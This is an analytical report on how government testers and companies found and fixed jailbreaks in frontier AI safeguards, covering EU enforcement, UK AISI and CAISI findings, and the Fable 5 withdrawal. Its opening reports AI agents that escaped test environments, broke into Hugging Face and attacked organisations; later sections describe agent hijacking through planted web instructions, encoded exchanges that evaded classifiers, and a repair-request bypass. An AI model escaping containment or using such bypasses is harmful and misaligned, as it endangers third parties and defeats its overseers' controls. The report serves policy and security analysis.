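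The Commission's first known use of these powers concerns agents that left their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

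Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

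On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced that it has tested either company's models itself.

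The Commission has moved more slowly than a reported jailbreak may require. It gained its powers in August, sent the requests by October and was still reading the answers in December, whereas the Fable 5 withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. It could start an evaluation sooner if it believed the danger was urgent, but it has not yet shown how quickly it can carry one out.

### The research exemption

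OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption covers the companies' testing. The exemption exists so that a developer can study a dangerous model in the laboratory without first meeting the rules for a finished product.

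Bloomberg's sources argued the opposite, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks would be weaker if it left out the period when a developer runs its model with the fewest safeguards. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and it is debatable whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one because the agent escapes.

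The outcome may depend on whether each model was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it. If it was, the exemption for work done before a model reaches the market would be much harder to claim. The Commission also asked whether any of the organisations attacked were based in the EU. If so, it would have a more direct reason to act.

The dispute matters less for an ordinary jailbreak report. If Europeans can already buy the model, the developer can't easily describe the flaw as part of its research. The exemption would mainly affect reports about unreleased models.

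### British testing by consent

British government testing of AI models still depends on the developer's consent. UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it could not require access when Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

The institute also has to rely on persuasion to get flaws fixed. This is often enough, because developers have good reasons to accept free help from expert attackers. OpenAI, for example, changed its safeguards after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5. Persuasion is weakest when a repair would be expensive or delay a launch, because the institute cannot order the company to wait.

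British access also depends partly on American decisions, and not only on export restrictions like the one in June. Conner's open questions about the unpublished American framework include whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could be unable to give UK AISI a new model to test, even if it wanted to.

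## Flaws that government testers found and developers fixed, 2025 to April 2026

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to repair a model, but companies have repaired many of the flaws that the two agencies reported to them privately. In the cases below, the testers discovered the flaws themselves, so these were not post-disclosure tests. As in those tests, though, the developer then has to change the safeguards, and someone has to check that the change worked.

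| Product tested | What government testers found | Time to a fix | Government check of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | An attack that took over a user's session about half the time | One business day | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent, biological safeguards | Seven universal attacks | Before launch, over four rounds | Still to come at launch |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | One jailbreak that got past every layer | Unfinished at release | None reported for this jailbreak |
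| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Several flaws, including universal jailbreaks | Not published | Testing continued, but no results published |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A universal jailbreak | No fix reported | None reported |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak | Several updates, undated | Prevented by a configuration problem |

### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, can operate websites where the user is logged in. That month CAISI found two new security flaws in it, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

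These were ordinary software flaws. According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, though CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had thought so. The CAISI team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about 50% of the time. Experts initially underrated the flaws because they considered them in isolation, and officials could easily do the same when they have to judge a reported flaw in a few days.

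OpenAI doesn't say how many trials the 50% success rate is based on. If CAISI succeeded in five of ten attempts, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 76% (Wilson method). But the exact rate matters little to an attacker who can set the same trap for thousands of users.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The fix was probably quick because part of the attack relied on conventional software bugs, whereas hijacking is much harder to eliminate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes tests at launch of the agent's training without the product's other defences. The agent resisted 95% of attempts to distract it with irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and give it away. Even so, the fix probably closed this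 route without making hijacking impossible, and an attacker who found a different software flaw could have tried combining it with hijacking in the same way.

OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. It doesn't give the success rate or the repair time, so OpenAI is the only source for both figures.

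### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued for months. OpenAI supplied a set of forbidden questions, and the institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would get them answered. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

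A jailbreak had to get past the model's own refusals and then two automated checks. A fast classifier flagged content about biology, and a slower reasoning model classified whether the content was dangerous. Each time the institute found a jailbreak that worked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked again.

UK AISI ran four rounds of testing, the early ones on an older model, o3. It found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote on launch day that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so it seems to have launched the product before UK AISI had checked the final fixes.

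Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still repairing a known flaw. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that got around the model's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content in most cases, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card of 7 August that this jailbreak "is being patched".

OpenAI added that anyone developing this jailbreak would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That is less reassuring about anyone who gets the finished prompt from someone else. They could skip the failed attempts that cause most of the warnings, and a jailbreak that evades every layer might not set off any further ones.

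Several other groups attacked GPT-5's biological safeguards before its release. Gray Swan, a security company, did so through a public platform where people compete to break models:

| Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of them with practically useful information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| Gray Swan's participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports; in a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other 2 were grading errors |
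| FAR.AI | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitor, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model itself, one of which evaded every layer |

UK AISI got further than the other groups, but it had inside information that they lacked, so the table doesn't show that its testers were more skilled. The table does suggest that deep access was worthwhile, because without UK AISI's result, OpenAI could have released GPT-5 believing that no jailbreak got high-quality answers past the monitor.

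By September UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's configuration, because harmful content could enter or leave the system without triggering the monitor. Improving the monitor wouldn't have helped with content that never reached it. In other cases OpenAI corrected the way it enforced its policies or gave its classifiers more training. It also used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found against its monitors as a test set to improve the monitors.

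OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a government confirming a fix, because the institute had repeatedly attacked the strengthened safeguards. But the judgement covers the system as a whole, and OpenAI doesn't say whether UK AISI retested the jailbreak that was still unfixed when GPT-5 was released.

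It is also unclear how the repairs affected harmless requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI published these figures with ChatGPT Agent in July and repeated them for GPT-5 in August, explaining that it had not retested the monitor because both products used the same one. The figures can't show whether later training made the monitor catch more attacks or only block more harmless biology requests.

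### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account of similar work on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. CAISI and UK AISI had tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including before the launches of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added safeguards. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which would have let them judge how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

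The agencies found flaws before and after release. Some attacks used hidden instructions to get past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. Others disguised harmful requests or answers, so Anthropic improved its detection and filtering.

One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that standard detection methods missed. Blocking only that encoding would have left Anthropic's system open to similar ones, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

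A redesign also takes more work to check than a patch. After a patch, testers can concentrate on the reported attack and close variants of it. A redesign may introduce weaknesses unrelated to that attack, so testers have to retest much of the system.

Anthropic doesn't describe the new design or say how long it took. The design may be related to the single classifier in the January 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues, since a classifier that processes the whole exchange is more likely to detect harm that is not apparent from the request or the answer alone.

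Anthropic had not finished fixing at least one flaw when it published its account. The government testers had built an automated system that refined attacks step by step, and it had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic doesn't say which agency found which flaw, and it gives no repair times or retest results. Both agencies kept getting access to Anthropic's latest systems, so they could have checked the repairs.

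### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5

The two cases from 2026 concern cyberattacks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. UK AISI had tested it with a monitor set to block dangerous requests and answers, and had developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when testers had up to 200 tries at each.

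Two different jailbreaks could produce that figure. If every try had the same independent chance of success, p, then 1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.778, so p is about 0.75%. An attacker would typically need more than 90 tries to get one answer, and OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing because it counts violations against each account. A jailbreak that worked immediately on 78% of the requests and never on the rest would get the same score but be much more dangerous. The success rate on a single try would distinguish between them, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

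OpenAI doesn't mention fixing this jailbreak either. Other red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the same monitor and found six complete ones. OpenAI judged that these need not delay the release, given their nature and the other safeguards, and said it would fix them later. It may have taken the same view of UK AISI's jailbreak.

After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026, OpenAI made "several updates to the safeguard stack" but doesn't say what they were. They could have included retraining the monitor or tightening the rules on what to block.

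UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because, according to OpenAI, the version the company had given it had a configuration problem. The Decoder instead reported that the problem was in the deployed version, which would be more serious because customers would have been using a misconfigured product. OpenAI's account is first-hand and more likely to be right on this point. It implies that the institute could have finished its check with a correctly configured copy.

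OpenAI had other evidence that the final safeguards worked. It had commissioned outside red-teamers to attack them, and it says the launch configuration blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. But it doesn't say that it tried UK AISI's jailbreak on that configuration. OpenAI (2026) updated the system card on 24 April with more information about safeguards for its programming interface, but the card still doesn't include a successful check by UK AISI.

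### What helped the repairs

The testers gave developers findings they could reproduce, which let OpenAI establish that seven attacks developed on older safeguards also worked on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI can begin its response to a reported jailbreak by checking that it is reproducible and that the automated safeguards missed it. Engineers then patch the safeguards, update the tests and decide whether the model needs retraining.

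The testers could also report their findings privately. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week, with technical staff who could work on specific problems. The testers could share complete prompts without exposing them to attackers, and could clear up a developer's misunderstanding of a report the same week.

Nobody had set a public deadline for the repairs. Security researchers who report software bugs often announce when they will publish the details, which pressures slow companies to act. OpenAI says its biological work with UK AISI was not tied to a particular launch. This gave its engineers time to look for the cause of a flaw, but it also meant outsiders couldn't see how long a flaw went unfixed.

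OpenAI still released three products before checks of their repairs were complete. ChatGPT Agent launched before further testing of its repairs, GPT-5 launched with a repair in progress, and GPT-5.5 launched without the institute's confirmation. OpenAI could have waited for the check in each case, but the voluntary arrangement did not require it to.

A government may not have these advantages after an outsider reports a jailbreak. The person who found it may have shared the prompt with others, and officials may have to decide whether to restrict the model before anyone has tested a fix.

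### The developers' accounts

Most of what is known about these fixes comes from the companies that made them, because NIST and the AI Security Institute both left the companies to publish the details. Both agencies depend on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives them a reason not to publicly contradict a company's favorable account.

The companies also choose which cases to describe. A developer that rejected a finding or took months to act on it would have little reason to write a blog post about it. The published cases therefore show that this kind of cooperation can work, but not how often it does.

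There are still reasons to believe these accounts. OpenAI reported that UK AISI could not verify its GPT-5.5 repair and that OpenAI had released GPT-5 before finishing another repair, even though both facts are unflattering. UK AISI's measurements of expert hours also support the general claim of progress, but UK AISI doesn't name the models it compared, so the measurements can't confirm any particular repair.

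OpenAI has since said that its own routine for GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026, is to reproduce reported jailbreaks, act to stop them and test again. It had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing time on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

No government tester could match that volume, but an agency that found a flaw could check the fix with far less effort by trying the same attack and some new variants on the released product. It could then publish which version it tested, when it tested it and whether any of the attacks still worked, without revealing how they were done.

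## The Fable 5 case: a reported bypass, two sets of tests and a withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and relied on its safeguards alone to prevent customers from using that model's strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with both, describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser with some of the browser's defences removed. Without safeguards, the model wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts (88%). Opus 4.8, previously the most capable model that Anthropic sold to the public, succeeded in 9%.

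Anthropic screened every exchange with two-stage classifiers modelled on those in its January study to keep customers from using this ability. When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work by then.

### Tests before the release

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Most testers worked from these tasks, while UK AISI chose its own approach.

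| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single answers, later for some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
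| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |

Much of this effort went into testing a stand-in for Fable 5. The private bounty, which used the real product, drew only a fiftieth as many attempts as the public one. Anthropic also concedes that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. ALICE, another outside testing company, completed none of the tasks but found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic later said that Amazon's bypass involved a borderline request.

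It is much less clear what the US government tested before the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, says the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and others to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The system card's account of those attacks names UK AISI but no American agency. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

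Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that another person close to Anthropic said only that officials had not objected in several conversations. This weaker claim is probably safer, because officials had no formal way to approve a release. The executive order on testing new models was a week old, and the framework it called for did not yet exist.

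### UK AISI's jailbreak and the word "universal"

UK AISI tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacks, including ones about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably make it complete a long attack and were still working on that when the model went on sale.

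Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described the result on launch day as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Three days later Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, because the system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and UK AISI's attack couldn't yet do this for long tasks.

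Still, Anthropic's wording gave a flattering impression. The company said in its 12 June statement that non-universal jailbreaks can elicit "some cyber information in specific circumstances". The UK jailbreak already worked in more than one area of cyberattack, and sometimes when the model acted as an agent as well as when it gave single answers. It was broader than a narrow jailbreak but not universal, so it fit neither of the company's two categories.

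The system card also says that Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. UK AISI got its first forbidden answers in hours, but it took longer to get past the classifiers on long agent tasks, which Anthropic had mainly designed them to stop. UK AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Comparing these times with the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5 in April therefore doesn't show which model had better safeguards.

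Officials acted after a report from Amazon and did not cite this jailbreak as their reason. Amazon's technique seems to have been much less powerful.

### What Amazon found

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including models made by Anthropic's rivals.

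Amazon has not published its report. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source software with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

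Using code with known flaws made the results easy to check but limited what the report could prove. A catalogued vulnerability may have been described in a model's training data. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be easier to spot than flaws that have survived years of expert review. Tests on either kind of code can't show whether the bypass would help someone discover a serious, unknown flaw in software that people use.

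Accounts differ somewhat on what the model produced. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns had already said that these centred on the model's ability to write such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept.

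These may describe the same material. A script that checks a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, so on an unrepaired system it can also serve as a simple demonstration of the attack. Defenders write this kind of code routinely, but an attacker could use it as a starting point.

Administration officials described a far more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports their view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced Mythos model. This view is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's account. The other five companies may have found something worse than Amazon did, but neither they nor the government has published such a finding. The government also lifted its restrictions after Anthropic's repair, and Anthropic's account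 of that repair covers only the behaviour in Amazon's report, which counts against the possibility of a worse finding.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But she also campaigned against the restrictions and got the report from Anthropic, the company they hurt. She told *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her. Amazon could resolve much of the dispute by publishing a version of the report without the prompts, but it has declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

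### What the government checked before it acted

A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and that "they felt they had 'proof'". This suggests that the NSA found the bypass credible. The agency has not published any findings, and it is not publicly known whether it tried the bypass on Fable 5 or only reviewed Amazon's report.

The NSA could have tried it. Fable 5 was on public sale, and the technique was simple enough that an analyst with the report could probably have repeated it within hours. At least some NSA analysts also had Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). With it they could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of the same underlying model under fewer safeguards. (They lost this access when the government restricted both models.)

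Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the government's ultimatum to Anthropic. That was enough time to confirm that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not really dispute, but probably not enough to answer the disputed questions of how widely it worked and what it added to other tools.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the order, has said more about it on the record than any other official. At a hearing in July, a member of Congress asked him about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, but he did not say that CAISI had tested the bypass before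 the order. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed.

The government may also have had reasons that no test of the bypass could address. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had been giving earlier Mythos models to a growing number of organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Officials had approved a list of 111, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

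Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* separately connected the order to fears that a Chinese group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But concern about who was using Mythos would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable 5's extra safeguards is a poor reason to restrict a model that was never meant to have them.

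If the Post's report is right, the NSA was not a disinterested reviewer either, because it was assessing evidence for a restriction it already wanted.

### The calls of 12 June

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials to decide what to do. Later that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. No transcript is public, and the account below comes mostly from unnamed people on each side who spoke to Politico, Fox Business and Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

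| Point in dispute | Officials | People close to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Hours of appeals, starting early on Friday | A 90-minute deadline, set in a call at 1 p.m. |
| Request | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model voluntarily | Take both models down |
| Evidence offered | A credible report that the NSA had seen | No details of the threat |
| Anthropic's answer | It brushed off the concern | It never refused to fix anything |

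The accounts of the timing can mostly be reconciled. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. expired at 2.30 p.m., and Anthropic says it received the order at 5.21 p.m., nearly three hours later. The company could therefore have faced a very short deadline and still spent hours on the phone with officials. The claim that these talks began early in the morning is harder to accept, because a person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei at around noon.

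The two sides also give similar accounts of much of what Amodei argued. He said the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a broad jailbreak that removed the safeguards altogether. Anthropic's representatives added that the bypass was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. According to a senior White House official, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

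David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI "czar", made the administration's case on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass of the guardrails around a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of the safety it campaigned for.

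Sacks's account is second-hand. He said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and he had fiercely criticized Anthropic for months. His account also goes further than the White House official's, in which Amodei asked for time and made no promise. An official who thought the danger was immediate may have taken that as a refusal.

Anthropic could not have fixed the flaw that afternoon. The eventual repair required training a new classifier, and more than two weeks passed before Fable 5 returned. So the choice on 12 June was whether to withdraw the model while everyone investigated. Officials could reasonably argue that a short pause would do less harm than a serious attack. Anthropic could reply that nobody had given it a reason to expect such an attack or said what would end the pause.

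Lutnick's letter imposing the licence requirement threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters reported that the letter did mention a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so the government named a danger without giving evidence for it.

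The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The security experts' objections

That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number soon approached 150, according to Axios. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. He had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

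The letter is good evidence that defenders value a model that can find and repair flaws. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon's report, because most signatories had not read the report, as Moussouris acknowledged.

Her own objection was that the researchers' requests had worked because defenders make the same requests every day. Someone repairing a program needs the model to find the flaw, explain why it matters and write a test for the repair. If Anthropic blocked such requests, the model would get worse at defence, while attackers could turn to foreign models that US export controls can't reach. She concluded that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed".

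The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, was more sympathetic to the government's concern. Its newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could present the kind of foreseeable risk that leads governments to intervene with other technologies. This argument depends on whether the safeguards were in fact easy to jailbreak. Getting routine repairs out of the model with an easy request doesn't show that its more dangerous abilities are as easy to reach.

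An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. This explains why the two sides so often addressed different questions. Anthropic and the experts were judging what the bypass had produced, while the officials worried about how much more the same model could produce if the bypass went further.

### Anthropic's counter-tests

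To show that the bypass had added little, Anthropic gave the problems in Amazon's report to weaker models. Its 12 June statement mentioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. By 30 June Anthropic had tested a longer list, and it reported two results:

- Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.
- All eight models that it tested on the single exploit produced the same demonstration. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

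If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model and Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not remove anyone's access to either.

Anthropic says that "many" models found the vulnerabilities but that "every" model it tested produced the exploit, so perhaps some of the smaller ones missed some of the vulnerabilities. It doesn't say how many trials it ran, how many false alarms each model raised, or whether the testers pointed the weaker models towards the right part of the code, which would have made the task much easier. Amazon has the report and could check all this, but it has not said publicly whether it agrees.

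Anthropic compared the models on the flaws that Amazon had used, which leaves open the more important question of whether the bypass would have worked on harder problems. If someone gave Fable 5 a large program containing a subtle flaw that Opus 4.8 can't find, asked for a repair in the same way, and Fable 5 found the flaw, the bypass would have provided a capability that Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is true of the results in the report if the counter-tests are sound, but Anthropic has not described a test of the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

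In a list of permitted and forbidden uses that it published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic says it aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It regards finding easier ones as low-risk, and repairing simple or already identified ones as harmless. But when a user submits code for repair, the classifier may be unable to assess how difficult the flaws are to find until the model has started to find them. Some requests that look like routine maintenance will therefore come close to the kind of discovery Anthropic aims to block, and a few may involve it.

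The same list puts exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The company described Amazon's result as routine defensive work, but the model did produce one demonstration of an exploit, which is at least partly within what the safeguards were supposed to stop. The result may still have been minor, since a proof of concept that a small model can also write is far from a usable weapon.

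Anthropic could also have checked whether anyone had used the technique before the withdrawal. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been available for only three days. It has not published the result of any search. Searching would be difficult because vast numbers of programmers ask AI models to repair their code, and almost all of them only want the code repaired.

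### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement, and that officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. The two sides stayed in contact. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, and Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part. One source told Axios that the government had involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem.

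Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the information that occasionally still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company has not published how many trials the 99% figure is based on or how many variants of the technique it tried.

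Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same answer from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair removed almost no capability from attackers, but it was much more valuable if officials were right that the bypass could give access to Mythos-level abilities, which Opus 4.8 lacks.

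Moussouris was partly right about the downside. The new classifier produces more false positives, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. When it announced the model's return, the company said that the new classifiers would "block more cybersecurity tasks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). That suggests a broader change than a patch for one technique. Users whose requests were blocked still got an answer from a weaker model, which was likely to be least adequate for defenders with difficult problems.

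Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's verdict on the old and new safeguards. It says that the researchers who tested them "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published no account of these tests, so outsiders can't tell how its researchers worded their verdict, how long they spent or what they attacked. Anthropic doesn't say whether they tried Amazon's technique on the new classifier, the most obvious test, or whether they tried UK AISI's jailbreak, which had given access to more of the model's abilities.

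If Anthropic reports the verdict accurately, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had set off the order. The verdict and the order may still be consistent, since strong safeguards can have one gap that needs closing. Anthropic also doesn't say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. If CAISI tested them before the release, its researchers may have formed their opinion before they knew about Amazon's bypass.

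### The return in stages

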